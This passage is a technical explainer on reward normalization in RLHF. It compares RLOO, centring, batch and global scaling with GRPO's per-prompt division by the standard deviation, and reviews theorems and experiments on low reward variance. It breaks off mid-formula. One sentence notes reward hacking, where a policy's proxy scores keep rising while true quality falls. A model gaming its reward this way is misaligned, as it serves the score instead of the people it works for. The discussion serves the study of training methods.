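# Reward normalization and group-relative advantages as remedies for low reward variance

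## How reward scores become policy updates

Reward normalization shifts and rescales scores before they are used to train a language model. In one form, group-relative advantages, an algorithm samples several answers to the same prompt and weights each answer by how its score compares with the others. Both techniques are part of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which turns a model that only continues text into one whose answers people prefer. The model writes answers, a second model scores them, and an optimizer makes the high-scoring answers more probable and the low-scoring ones less so.

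When the scoring model gives nearly the same score to every answer, the optimizer gets only a weak training signal. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm from 2024, divides the scores for each prompt by their standard deviation, so that small differences count as much as large ones. Some researchers think this division fixes the weak signal, while others think it amplifies the scoring model's errors.

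### The policy and the reward model

A language model assigns a probability to every possible answer $y$ to a prompt $x$. Reinforcement learning researchers call this distribution a policy and write it as $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$, where $\theta$ stands for the model's adjustable parameters. The model produces an answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, so the probability of the whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the prompt and the tokens before it.

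The reward model is a second network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns one number, $r(x,y)$. Its training data are comparisons: a person, or another AI system, reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. To get from choices to numbers, most developers use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from the statistics of paired comparisons. It sets the probability that the preferred answer $y_+$ beats the rejected answer $y_-$ at

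$$P(y_+ \succ y_- \mid x)=\frac{e^{r(x,y_+)}}{e^{r(x,y_+)}+e^{r(x,y_-)}}=\sigma\big(r(x,y_+)-r(x,y_-)\big),$$

where $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function. Training minimizes $-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_+)-r(x,y_-)\big)$ over all the comparisons.

That loss depends only on the difference between two scores. Adding 10 to the score of every answer to one prompt leaves the loss unchanged, so training does not determine the overall level of scores for each prompt. A score of 0.5 therefore means nothing by itself, but on the Bradley-Terry scale a gap of 2 points between two answers corresponds to an 88% chance that people prefer the higher-scored one, and a gap of 0.02 to a 50.5% chance. Developers set the level by convention. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which proposed training on comparisons without a separate reward model, describes the earlier custom of shifting rewards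 to a mean of zero.

### The policy gradient

Training then adjusts $\theta$ to raise the average score of the policy's own answers. The difficulty is that the optimizer cannot differentiate through the act of sampling a sentence. The policy gradient gets round this with an identity: the gradient of the average score equals the average, over sampled answers, of the score times the gradient of the answer's log-probability. One may also subtract from the score any baseline $b(x)$ that does not depend on the answer:

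$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\Big[\big(r(x,y)-b(x)\big)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\Big].$$

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) shows why the baseline $b(x)$ doesn't change the true gradient. The average of $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ over the policy's answers is $\sum_y\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$, the gradient of the total probability. Total probability is always 1, so its gradient is zero, and multiplying it by $b(x)$ still gives zero. By the same argument, the arbitrary level that Bradley-Terry training leaves in the scores has no effect on the true gradient.

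In practice the optimizer samples a group of $G$ answers to a prompt and forms the estimate

$$\hat g=\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}A_i\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x).$$

The advantage of answer $i$ is $A_i$. The policy update raises the answer's probability if $A_i$ is positive and lowers it if $A_i$ is negative, in proportion to the size of $A_i$. Because the log-probability of an answer is a sum over its tokens, every token in the answer gets the same $A_i$.

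Earlier RLHF systems mostly used Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which trains an extra network, often about as large as the policy, to predict the baseline. In *Back to Basics*, Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) argued that pre-trained language models don't need this extra network. They noted that the reward model scores only complete answers, so the algorithm can treat each answer as a single action. In their experiments, the plain policy gradient beat PPO by 3.2 to 20.3% in win rate, depending on the dataset and the base model. Results like this encouraged methods that compute the baseline from the sampled scores.

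PPO and GRPO also clip the ratio of new to old probabilities to limit how far the policy can move over repeated updates on the same samples. If each set of samples is used for only one update, that ratio is 1, so clipping has no effect and the update depends almost entirely on the advantage.

### The KL penalty

The reward model is only a stand-in for what people want, and a policy that pursues its scores without restraint drifts into text that scores well and reads badly. Ahmadian and colleagues call a penalty crucial for this reason: without one, the coherence of the answers degrades. The usual remedy subtracts from the objective a term

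$$\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)=\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right],$$

in which $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is usually the policy as it stood before reinforcement learning and $\beta$ sets the strength of the pull back towards it. Ahmadian and colleagues fold this term into each answer's reward. GRPO keeps it apart, as a separate term in the loss, so whatever GRPO does to the scores it does not do to the penalty.

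Many recent training runs set $\beta$ to zero, which removes the penalty. In his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), Nathan Lambert links the decline of the penalty to the move towards verifiable rewards, where a program checks whether, for example, a mathematical answer is correct. Liu and colleagues reason that the penalty keeps the policy near the answers on which a learned reward model is accurate, whereas a rule-based checker's accuracy is not limited to such a region. This reasoning does not justify dropping the penalty when the scores come from a learned reward model.

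### Reward variance

How much signal a prompt carries depends on how far apart the scores of the policy's own answers lie. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, measure this by the reward variance:

$$\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}[r(x,y)]=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\Big[\big(r(x,y)-\mathbb{E}_{y'\sim\pi_\theta}[r(x,y')]\big)^2\Big]=\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim\pi_\theta}\Big[\big(r(x,y)-r(x,y')\big)^2\Big].$$

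The second form is easier to picture, as half the average squared difference between the scores of two independently drawn answers. Expanding the square gives twice the mean of $r^2$ minus twice the square of the mean of $r$, which is twice the variance. Reward variance depends on the reward model, the policy and the prompt. A reward model that scores good essays far above terrible ones may still produce almost no reward variance for a policy that writes only good essays.

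Reward variance also depends on the scale of the scores, since multiplying every score by $c$ multiplies the variance by $c^2$. Razin and colleagues therefore put their reward models on a common scale before comparing them. They prove that low reward variance makes learning slow under the plain objective, no matter how accurately the reward model ranks outputs.

The variance of gradient estimates, which is easily confused with reward variance, measures how much $\hat g$ would change if one sampled a new set of answers. Engineers want it low, and they can reduce it with larger groups or a better baseline. Larger groups do not change reward variance, so sampling a thousand answers with nearly equal scores gives a more precise estimate of a gradient that is still tiny.

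### Five ways to compute the advantage

The scores of a group are $r_1,\dots,r_G$, with mean $\bar r$ and standard deviation $s$. Common methods differ in what they subtract from $r_i$ and what they divide the result by.

REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO), which Ahmadian and colleagues brought to language models, compares each answer with the average of the others:

$$A_i^{\mathrm{RLOO}}=r_i-\frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j\neq i}r_j.$$

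RLOO computes each answer's baseline without using that answer's own score, so the argument about $b(x)$ applies and the estimate is exactly unbiased. It uses no constant from other prompts and does not divide the advantage by anything.

Liu and colleagues' method, Dr. GRPO (for "GRPO Done Right"), subtracts the mean of the whole group. The result is the centred advantage:

$$A_i^{\mathrm{centred}}=r_i-\bar r.$$

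Here each answer's score is included in its own baseline with weight $1/G$, which multiplies the expected update by $(G-1)/G$ without changing its direction. Multiplying the centred advantage by $G/(G-1)$ gives RLOO's advantage exactly. If the group size is fixed, this factor is the same for every prompt, so adjusting the learning rate can compensate for it. Dr. GRPO also removes a division by answer length from GRPO's loss, a change unrelated to the scale of the scores.

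GRPO itself comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), in which Zhihong Shao and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics questions. Their formula is the group-normalized advantage, which some authors call per-prompt whitening:

$$A_i^{\mathrm{group}}=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{s+\varepsilon}.$$

Later versions added $\varepsilon$ to the original formula. Both $\bar r$ and $s$ come from a single group, so each prompt has its own divisor. Shao and colleagues sampled 64 answers per question, scored them with a learned reward model and set $\beta$ to 0.04. Accuracy rose from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH, a set of competition problems, and from 82.9% to 88.2% on the easier GSM8K. These figures compare the model before and after all of the reinforcement learning, so they do not isolate the effect of the division.

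The paper's arguments for scoring answers in groups mostly support subtracting the group's mean reward. The mean replaces PPO's separate value network, and scoring answers relative to one another suits a reward model trained on comparisons. Subtracting the mean removes only the overall reward level for each prompt, which Bradley-Terry training leaves arbitrary. Dividing by the group's standard deviation is harder to justify this way, because it discards the size of the reward gaps within a prompt, which the Bradley-Terry loss does determine.

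A fourth method keeps the group's mean but takes the divisor from the whole batch, meaning all the prompts in one training step. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *REINFORCE++*, use this batch-normalized advantage for tasks with several answers per prompt:

$$A_i^{\mathrm{batch}}=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{s_{\mathrm{batch}}+\varepsilon},$$

where $s_{\mathrm{batch}}$ is the standard deviation of the centred scores of all the prompts together. Every prompt in the step shares this divisor. In a batch of a thousand or more answers it hardly moves from one step to the next, so Hu and colleagues treat it as close to a constant. This is also the older habit. As Liu and colleagues remark, practitioners of reinforcement learning have long normalized advantages, typically across an entire batch.

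Global reward scaling acts earlier, on the scores themselves. It replaces $r$ with $(r-m)/c$, using one shift $m$ and one divisor $c$ for all prompts. An early RLHF paper, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), chose the constants so that the scores had mean 0 and variance 1 across the training prompts and the starting model's answers. The purpose was to keep the scale steady, since the experimenters in some runs retrained the reward model along the way. *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (2024) gives a running version that estimates both constants from the current batch. Scaling of this kind leaves each prompt's arbitrary level in the scores, so it still needs a baseline. Once the group's mean has gone, $m$ has cancelled and only the shared divisor remains:

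$$A_i^{\mathrm{global}}=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{c}.$$

If GRPO follows, $c$ cancels too, because dividing by the group's own standard deviation undoes any scaling that came before.

Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer*, the documentation for a widely used training library, describes a single setting that offers scaling by group, scaling by batch or no scaling. It warns that without scaling, the size of an update depends directly on the raw scale of the rewards. A developer who switches scaling off and changes nothing else therefore also changes the effective learning rate, which complicates any comparison between the options.

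The small constant $\varepsilon$ prevents division by zero. If all the answers in a group get the same score, $r_i-\bar r$ and $s$ are both zero. With $\varepsilon$ in the denominator, the result is zero rather than undefined, and the group contributes no reward signal. *AgentMath* (2025), a paper on training models to solve mathematics with software tools, describes its version as a constant for numerical stability. A typical $\varepsilon$ is too small to distinguish a trivial spread from a large one. To do that, it would have to be comparable in size to $s$.

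### Two prompts, worked by hand

For example, a reward model might score four answers to prompt A at 0.49, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.51, and four answers to prompt B at −1, 0, 0 and 1.

The mean score is 0.50 for A and 0 for B. Subtracting the means leaves −0.01, 0, 0, 0.01 for A and −1, 0, 0, 1 for B. The variance of A's scores is the average of the squared deviations, $(0.0001+0+0+0.0001)/4=0.00005$, and that of B's is $(1+0+0+1)/4=0.5$. B's estimated reward variance is 10,000 times A's. The standard deviations are the square roots, about 0.00707 and 0.707, which differ by a factor of 100. Dividing each deviation by its group's standard deviation gives $0.01/0.00707\approx1.41$ for the best answer to A and $1/0.707\approx1.41$ for the best answer to B.

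For batch normalization, suppose these two prompts make up the whole batch, so the eight centred scores have a standard deviation of about 0.50. For global scaling, suppose the shared divisor $c$ is 2. The table leaves out $\varepsilon$.

| Method | Divisor | Advantages for A | Advantages for B | Ratio, B to A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centring alone (Dr. GRPO) | none | −0.01, 0, 0, 0.01 | −1, 0, 0, 1 | 100 |
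| RLOO | none | −0.013, 0, 0, 0.013 | −1.33, 0, 0, 1.33 | 100 |
| Global scaling, then centring | 2 for both | −0.005, 0, 0, 0.005 | −0.5, 0, 0, 0.5 | 100 |
| Batch normalization | 0.50 for both | −0.02, 0, 0, 0.02 | −2, 0, 0, 2 | 100 |
| Group normalization (GRPO) | 0.00707 for A, 0.707 for B | −1.41, 0, 0, 1.41 | −1.41, 0, 0, 1.41 | 1 |

Four of the five methods keep the ratio of 100 between the prompts and differ only by a factor that a change in learning rate could reproduce. Only group normalization removes the ratio. Implementation details change the figures but not this result. Computing the standard deviation with $G-1$ instead of $G$ changes the table's 1.41 to 1.22 for both prompts. An $\varepsilon$ of 0.0001 would lower A's top advantage from 1.41 to 1.39. A batch divisor computed from the raw scores would be 0.56, because it would include the gap between the two prompts' average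 scores, which Bradley-Terry training does not determine.

On the Bradley-Terry scale, the best answer to B would beat the worst in about 88% of comparisons, and the best answer to A would beat the worst in 50.5%, yet GRPO weights the two contrasts equally. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) observe in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* that with Bradley-Terry rewards, dividing by the standard deviation magnifies even very small differences to order one. Whether differences of a hundredth of a point deserve that weight depends on how accurate the reward model is. If the answer with 0.51 really is a little better than the one with 0.49, GRPO has learned from a difference that the other methods would nearly ignore. If the reward model can be off by a few hundredths on any answer, the order of the four is mostly luck.

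## Why low reward variance slows learning

Nearly equal scores give a weak training signal, even if every answer is poor and the policy has much to gain. Razin, Zhou and colleagues proved in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models* (2023) that low reward variance makes a single update small. In 2025, Razin and different co-authors extended the result in the paper on reward models as teachers, showing that low variance also makes the whole training run take longer.

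### The vanishing gradient

Write $V(x)$ for the policy's average score on prompt $x$. With $V(x)$ as the baseline, the policy gradient for that prompt is

$$\nabla_\theta V(x)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\Big[\big(r(x,y)-V(x)\big)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\Big].$$

By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the average of a product cannot exceed the product of the two factors' root-mean-square sizes. The root-mean-square size of $r(x,y)-V(x)$ is the standard deviation of the scores, so

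$$\|\nabla_\theta V(x)\|\;\le\;\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}[r(x,y)]}\;\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\,\|\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\|^2}\;\le\;2LJ\,\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}[r(x,y)]}.$$

$L$ is the maximum length of an answer in tokens, and $J$ is an upper bound on how strongly the network's raw next-token scores respond to a small change in its parameters. Neither depends on the reward model. If $L$ and $J$ are the same for prompts A and B in the example above, the upper bound on the gradient is a hundredth as large for A as for B.

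For scores between −1 and 1, the bound on the gradient that Razin and colleagues published in 2023 is $6LJ\sigma^{2/3}$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the reward. The Cauchy-Schwarz version is a little tighter, because $\sigma$ is smaller than $\sigma^{2/3}$ when $\sigma$ is below 1, but both bounds reach zero when $\sigma$ does. Both are upper bounds, so low reward variance guarantees a small gradient, but high reward variance doesn't guarantee a large one.

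The same paper also covers PPO, whose gradient equals the plain policy gradient at the start of each iteration and differs from it later only as far as the policy has moved within the iteration. Adam, the standard optimizer, rescales the gradient of the whole batch, so a prompt whose responses have nearly equal scores still contributes almost nothing compared with the other prompts. A higher learning rate doesn't change that prompt's share of the gradient either.

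To see how often this happens, the 2023 team trained two small language models, GPT-2 and T5-base, on GRUE, a collection of seven text-generation datasets. In three of the datasets, many prompts had near-zero reward variance and low scores. One was NarrativeQA, where the model answers questions about a passage. Before training, the model often continued the passage instead of answering, so all its samples scored about equally badly. Across NarrativeQA's prompts, the initial standard deviation of a prompt's scores had a correlation of 0.48 with how much reinforcement learning changed its average score. For supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to reproduce reference answers, the correlation was 0.05.

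These results might instead occur because good answers are so rare that the optimizer never samples one. To test this, the team built classification tasks with few enough possible outputs to compute the gradient exactly, without sampling. They first taught a network several random labels for each input and then rewarded a label outside that set. Reinforcement learning still stalled on those inputs, while supervised training soon reached the maximum reward. For a simplified linear model, they proved that the time reinforcement learning needs grows at least as fast as $1/\sigma^2$, where $\sigma$ is the initial standard deviation of the rewards. For supervised training, it grows no faster than $\ln(1/\sigma)$.

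On NarrativeQA, simply raising the learning rate by a factor of 10, 100 or 1,000 lowered the final reward from 0.101 to 0.053 or less. Adding a supervised phase before reinforcement learning raised it to 0.537. A smaller supervised phase, with 1% of the labelled inputs and 40% of the steps, still reached 96% of the reward that the full phase gave. These experiments used small models and no reward model trained on human feedback.

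### From a small gradient to a slow run

A small gradient at the start does not prove that training will be slow, because the gradient might grow quickly once the policy begins to move. In 2025 Razin and colleagues ruled this out. They analysed gradient flow, the limit of very small learning rates, in which the parameters move continuously along the exact gradient of the average score minus the KL penalty. Let $t_\gamma$ be the time until the average reward on some prompt has risen by $\gamma$. For scores between −1 and 1,

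$$t_\gamma\;\ge\;\frac{C}{8L^2J^2}\left(\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi_{\theta(0)}(\cdot\mid x)}[r(x,y)]\Big]\right)^{-1/3},\qquad C=\min\left\{1-e^{-\gamma/9},\,1-e^{-7/(3\beta)}\right\}.$$

The expectation is over the training prompts, and $\pi_{\theta(0)}$ is the policy before training. If the average reward variance is a million times smaller, the minimum time is a hundred times longer. The bound applies to true quality as well as to the reward model's score, because the policy's answers change little when its parameters have barely moved.

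The proof tracks how fast the variance itself can grow. Let $v$ be the average variance of the scores after subtracting the KL term, which is zero at the start, so that $v(0)$ is the ordinary reward variance. The variance can change only as fast as the parameters move, and the gradient bound limits their speed to a multiple of $v^{1/3}$. This gives

$$\frac{dv}{dt}\;\le\;24L^2J^2\,v^{4/3}.$$

A quantity that starts small and satisfies this inequality stays small until a time of order $v(0)^{-1/3}$. The higher derivatives of the objective vanish along with the gradient, so the policy starts on a wide plateau. In theory, $J$ could still increase sharply during training, but Razin and colleagues take the correlations in their experiments as evidence that it does not increase enough to matter.

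The exponent −1/3 comes from the 2/3 power in the gradient bound. With the Cauchy-Schwarz bound, the same argument gives −1/2, which the paper also proves for a simpler class of policies. Rescaling the scores gives −1/2 as well. Without a KL penalty, dividing every score by 1,000 divides the variance by a million and every gradient by 1,000, so training takes exactly 1,000 times as long to follow the same path.

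When gradients are exact, a higher learning rate easily undoes such uniform shrinkage. Correction is harder when some prompts have high reward variance and others have very low variance, because any shared factor that helps the low-variance prompts also enlarges the updates from the high-variance ones. When gradients are instead estimated from a few sampled answers, noise may dominate the estimate where the true gradient is tiny, and multiplying the scores multiplies the noise too. Razin and colleagues tried such scaling in preliminary runs and it did not change their results, though they leave open that subtler scaling with more samples per prompt could help.

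### Accurate reward models that teach slowly

Reward models are usually judged by accuracy, the share of answer pairs they rank correctly. Accuracy ignores how much the two rewards in a pair differ. Razin and colleagues' second theorem concerns tabular policies, which have a separate adjustable number for every possible answer to every prompt. It shows that for any such starting policy, there is a perfectly accurate reward model under which true quality rises arbitrarily slowly, and an almost completely inaccurate one under which it rises fast.

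The slow reward model ranks all answers correctly, but its scores all lie between 0 and $1/T$. The time to improve is therefore at least proportional to $T$, which can be arbitrarily large. The fast reward model gives a score of 1 to a single good answer and very low scores, in the wrong order, to everything else. The policy moves towards the good answer in a time of order $1/p$, where $p$ is that answer's starting probability. In a more general version of the theorem, the two reward models can have almost any accuracies instead of these extremes.

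The proof does not show that accuracy is harmful. With an inaccurate reward model, long training tends to end in reward hacking, where scores keep rising while true quality falls. Accuracy is also all that matters in best-of-N sampling, which draws N answers and returns the highest-scoring one. This method uses only the order of the scores, and the paper proves that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for it.

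A third theorem shows that the best reward model depends on the policy. For example, a prompt may have two good answers. One reward model gives 1 to the first answer and −1 to everything else, and a second reward model does the same for the second answer. A policy that often writes the first answer and almost never the second learns quickly from the first reward model and arbitrarily slowly from the second. For a policy with the opposite tendencies, the ranking of the reward models reverses, even if both policies start with the same average quality. Dividing by the group's standard deviation would not help the slow pairing, because nearly every group would contain only scores of −1. *RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark for reward models, reports a related pattern from real training. Its accuracy scores strongly predicted success in best-of-N sampling, but success in RLHF also depended on whether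 the policy and the reward model came from the same model lineage.

All three theorems assume exact gradients and gradient flow, and the last two also assume tabular policies, in which nothing learned on one prompt carries over to another. All three also apply to the plain objective, without per-prompt normalization. GRPO divides each prompt's advantages by the standard deviation of that prompt's rewards, so its updates do not follow the gradient of the average score, and the lower bound does not apply to them. *MMR1* (2025), a paper on training models to reason about images and text, argues that prompts with higher reward variance still guarantee more progress under GRPO, after constants are rescaled. But the rescaling includes each prompt's standard deviation, which varies between prompts, so comparing prompts requires a further argument.

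### Experiments with RLOO

Razin and colleagues tested the theory on real language models. They used ArmoRM, a strong public reward model, in place of human judges, so "true reward" in their results means ArmoRM's score. The policy was Pythia-2.8B, an open language model with 2.8 billion parameters, after supervised fine-tuning on the AlpacaFarm instruction dataset. The prompts came from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. They used about 33,000 of them to train reward models and about 8,300 for reinforcement learning.

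The team trained five reward models that differed only in their training data. For 100%, 75%, 50%, 25% or 0% of the prompts, the comparison pairs were on-policy: the starting policy had written both answers. The pairs for the remaining prompts came from UltraFeedback. ArmoRM labelled all the pairs. A sixth reward model, built by hand, had perfect accuracy and low reward variance.

| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's own answers | Accuracy on UltraFeedback answers |
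|---|---|---|---|
| 100% on-policy pairs | 0.630 | 0.660 | 0.630 |
| 75% | 0.616 | 0.656 | 0.732 |
| 50% | 0.555 | 0.640 | 0.758 |
| 25% | 0.438 | 0.616 | 0.754 |
| 0% | 0.314 | 0.587 | 0.762 |
| Constructed, perfectly accurate | 0.111 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| ArmoRM itself | 0.256 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

On-policy preference data doubled the reward variance, plausibly because Bradley-Terry training widens the gaps between the kinds of answers it compares. The increase was similar with the smaller Pythia-1B, from 0.374 to 0.660. There was almost no increase when the policy had been fine-tuned on UltraFeedback, where the variance was 0.746 without on-policy pairs and 0.755 with only on-policy pairs. The policy's answers then resembled those in the dataset, so the two kinds of training pairs hardly differed.

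These variances depend on how the team scaled the scores. For each reward model, they took ten answers to each of 500 prompts, computed one mean and one standard deviation over all 5,000 scores, and used those two constants throughout training. This global reward scaling fixes the total variance at 1, so the figures in the table are roughly the share of the variance that lies within prompts. The rest comes from differences between prompts' average scores, which account for about three quarters of the total for ArmoRM. Bradley-Terry training leaves each prompt's average score arbitrary, so a reward model could show low reward variance on this scale merely because its averages differ widely from prompt to prompt. The shared divisor would then also shrink the useful gaps between answers to the same prompt.

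The team trained with RLOO, using two answers per prompt and a KL coefficient of 0.05. The constructed reward model raised the true reward much more slowly than the less accurate trained ones did. In the first couple of epochs, training on a learned reward model even beat training on ArmoRM directly. With longer training, the true reward under the learned models levelled off sooner and could fall. One clear advantage of the accurate reward models was that they left the policy closer to its starting point at any given level of true reward.

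Razin and colleagues then correlated each reward model's initial reward variance with the proxy and true gains after one epoch, which in their software is half a pass through the prompts. The proxy gain is the increase in the score used for training, and the true gain is the increase in the ground-truth score. They repeated this with Pythia-1B in four variations.

| Experiment | Correlation with proxy gain | Correlation with true gain |
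|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.982 | 0.834 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.941 | 0.409 |
| Pythia-1B, different global scaling | 0.936 | 0.279 |
| Pythia-1B, policy fine-tuned on UltraFeedback | 0.662 | 0.259 |
| Pythia-1B, another reward model as ground truth | 0.887 | 0.391 |

Each of these Pearson coefficients is computed from six reward models, the five trained ones and the constructed one. With six points, a correlation must exceed about 0.81 to be statistically significant at the 5% level. The correlation with proxy gain exceeds this threshold in four of the five experiments, but the correlation with true gain does so only in the first. The narrow range of reward variance among the five trained reward models, from 0.685 to 0.755, partly explains the weak result after fine-tuning on UltraFeedback.

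Differences in scale could explain some of the correlation with proxy gain. If a reward model spreads its scores more widely within prompts, the same improvement in the policy appears as a larger gain on that model's scale. The run with different global scaling controls for this by dividing each reward model's scores by the square root of its average variance within prompts. The correlation with proxy gain hardly changed, so scale cannot be the main explanation. Reward variance thus predicts how fast a policy raises the score it trains on much more reliably than it predicts how fast the answers improve. An average of reward variance and accuracy tracked true gain better in every experiment, though only slightly after fine-tuning on UltraFeedback.

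### The constructed reward model

Among the five trained reward models, reward variance and accuracy on the policy's own answers rise together, so comparing these models cannot show which of the two drives learning. To separate them, Razin and colleagues constructed a model by multiplying ArmoRM's scores by 0.001 on half of the training prompts.

The multiplication preserves every ranking but cuts the reward variance on those prompts by a factor of a million. Global scaling cannot correct this because it divides the rewards on all prompts by the same number. With RLOO, the policy in effect trains on half of its prompts and learns almost nothing from the rest. The paper reports similar results for other fractions of prompts and other shrinking factors.

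The average reward variance fell only from 0.256 to 0.111, which raises the −1/3 bound by a factor of about 1.3. The bound for tabular policies fits better because it applies to each prompt separately, and it rises a thousandfold on the prompts whose scores were shrunk. The slow learning is therefore good evidence that correct rankings are not enough under RLOO, but weaker evidence about ordinary reward models, which do not shrink their scores a thousandfold on a random half of the prompts. GRPO's division by the standard deviation would almost entirely cancel the factor of 0.001, so this reward model is a natural test of whether normalization restores learning.

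### The runs with GRPO

The paper does include GRPO, but in a different experiment. To check the theorem about policies and reward models, the team trained several policies on each of four public reward models, first with RLOO. The reward model that gave the largest true gain depended on the policy. It was RM-Tulu-V2-8B for a fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B and GRM-Llama-3.2-3B for the instruction-tuned version of the same model. RM-Gemma-2B had the highest reward variance for every policy and produced the largest proxy gains, but it was the least accurate on the policies' own answers and never gave the largest true gain.

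The team then repeated the runs for the three smaller policies using GRPO instead of RLOO. The ranges below cover the four reward models.

| Policy | Reward variance | True gain with RLOO | True gain with GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B, fine-tuned | 0.405–0.549 | 0.108–0.176 | 0.067–0.131 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, fine-tuned | 0.500–0.644 | 0.274–0.320 | 0.274–0.290 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.261–0.336 | 0.097–0.124 | 0.139–0.159 |

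These runs used two answers per prompt. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that, in this case, GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation leaves only the sign of the difference between the two scores.

GRPO outperformed RLOO with all four reward models on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, the policy with the lowest reward variance, as expected if normalization helps where variance is low. However, the experiments kept the learning rate fixed, so a change in typical update size may explain part of the difference. On Pythia-1B, true gains were 26% to 55% smaller under GRPO than under RLOO, while proxy gains differed by at most 16%.

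None of these combinations had reward variance nearly as low as that of the constructed reward model, whose variance on half the prompts was a million times lower than ArmoRM's. The paper therefore leaves open whether GRPO would make training with that model effective, and no later study appears to have tested this. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) compares training with and without the division, but on math problems from GSM8K and MATH. *Harnessing the Power of Reinforcement Learning for Language-Model-Based Information Retriever* (2025) found that GRPO's division did harm in groups with almost identical rewards. The tiny differences in those groups were sampling noise, whereas in the constructed model even the smallest difference gives the better response the higher reward.

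## What dividing by the group's standard deviation changes

We can use algebra to predict much of what GRPO would do with the constructed reward model. Supporters and critics of dividing by the standard deviation accept this algebra but disagree about whether its consequences help.

### Rescaled scores give the same advantages

Suppose every score for a prompt changes from $r_i$ to $a r_i+b$, with $a$ positive. The group's mean becomes $a\bar r+b$ and its standard deviation becomes $as$. Leaving out $\varepsilon$, the advantage is

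$$\frac{(ar_i+b)-(a\bar r+b)}{as}=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{s},$$

the same as before. Only the relative spacing of the scores matters, which is why prompts A and B in the worked example got identical advantages from GRPO.

The overall size of the advantages is fixed too. The sample standard deviation satisfies $s^2=\frac{1}{G-1}\sum_i(r_i-\bar r)^2$, so in any group with at least two different scores

$$\sum_{i=1}^{G}\big(A_i^{\mathrm{group}}\big)^2=\frac{\sum_i(r_i-\bar r)^2}{s^2}=G-1.$$

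If the rewards are not all equal, dividing by the group's sample standard deviation, which uses $G-1$ in the denominator, makes the squared advantages sum to $G-1$. The root-mean-square advantage in a group of eight is then always 0.94. With the population formula, which divides by $G$, the squared advantages sum to $G$ and the root-mean-square advantage is 1. Under the sample formula, the largest possible advantage is $(G-1)/\sqrt G$, or 2.47 for eight answers. It occurs when one answer beats seven tied ones, whether by ten points or by a thousandth of a point.

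Dividing by the group's standard deviation enlarges errors in the scores by the same factor as real differences. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that when rewards are noisy, a lower bound on the squared error of a prompt's gradient estimate grows as one over the reward variance.

### Each prompt's weight in the batch

For one sampled group, $s$ is a single positive number, so it factors out of the prompt's gradient estimate:

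$$\hat g_{\mathrm{group}}=\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{r_i-\bar r}{s}\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)=\frac{1}{s}\,\hat g_{\mathrm{centred}}.$$

Dividing by the group's standard deviation $s$ changes neither the order of the answers nor the direction of the prompt's gradient. But GRPO scales each prompt's gradient by its own $1/s$, so the sum over the batch can point in a different direction.

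How uneven these multipliers are depends on the kind of reward. In *Many Right Answers, One Training Example*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained models to recommend films, books and music. They show that with eight answers scored 0 or 1, the multiplier stays within a factor of 1.51 of a constant. With fractional scores, it can vary far more. If a score is the share of 40 people who suggested a title, the only answer in a group that matches any suggestion can get the same advantage whether one person suggested that title or all 40 did.

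Even with scores of 0 and 1, the reweighting is noticeable over a whole dataset. In *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, Bay and Yearick (2026) calculated its effect on Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 mathematics problems with measured success rates. Dividing by the standard deviation raised extremely easy or hard problems' share of the gradient from 13.9% to 24.7%.

The division also affects clipping indirectly. When it makes an advantage larger, the probability ratio reaches a clipping threshold (usually 0.8 or 1.2) in fewer updates, although the thresholds themselves stay the same. On a low-variance prompt, a ratio that would never reach the threshold with centred advantages may reach it under GRPO. This doesn't happen by default in Hugging Face's trainer, which uses each set of answers for only one update.

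### Two answers per prompt

With $G=2$, the mean lies halfway between the two scores and $s=|r_1-r_2|/\sqrt2$. The advantages are therefore

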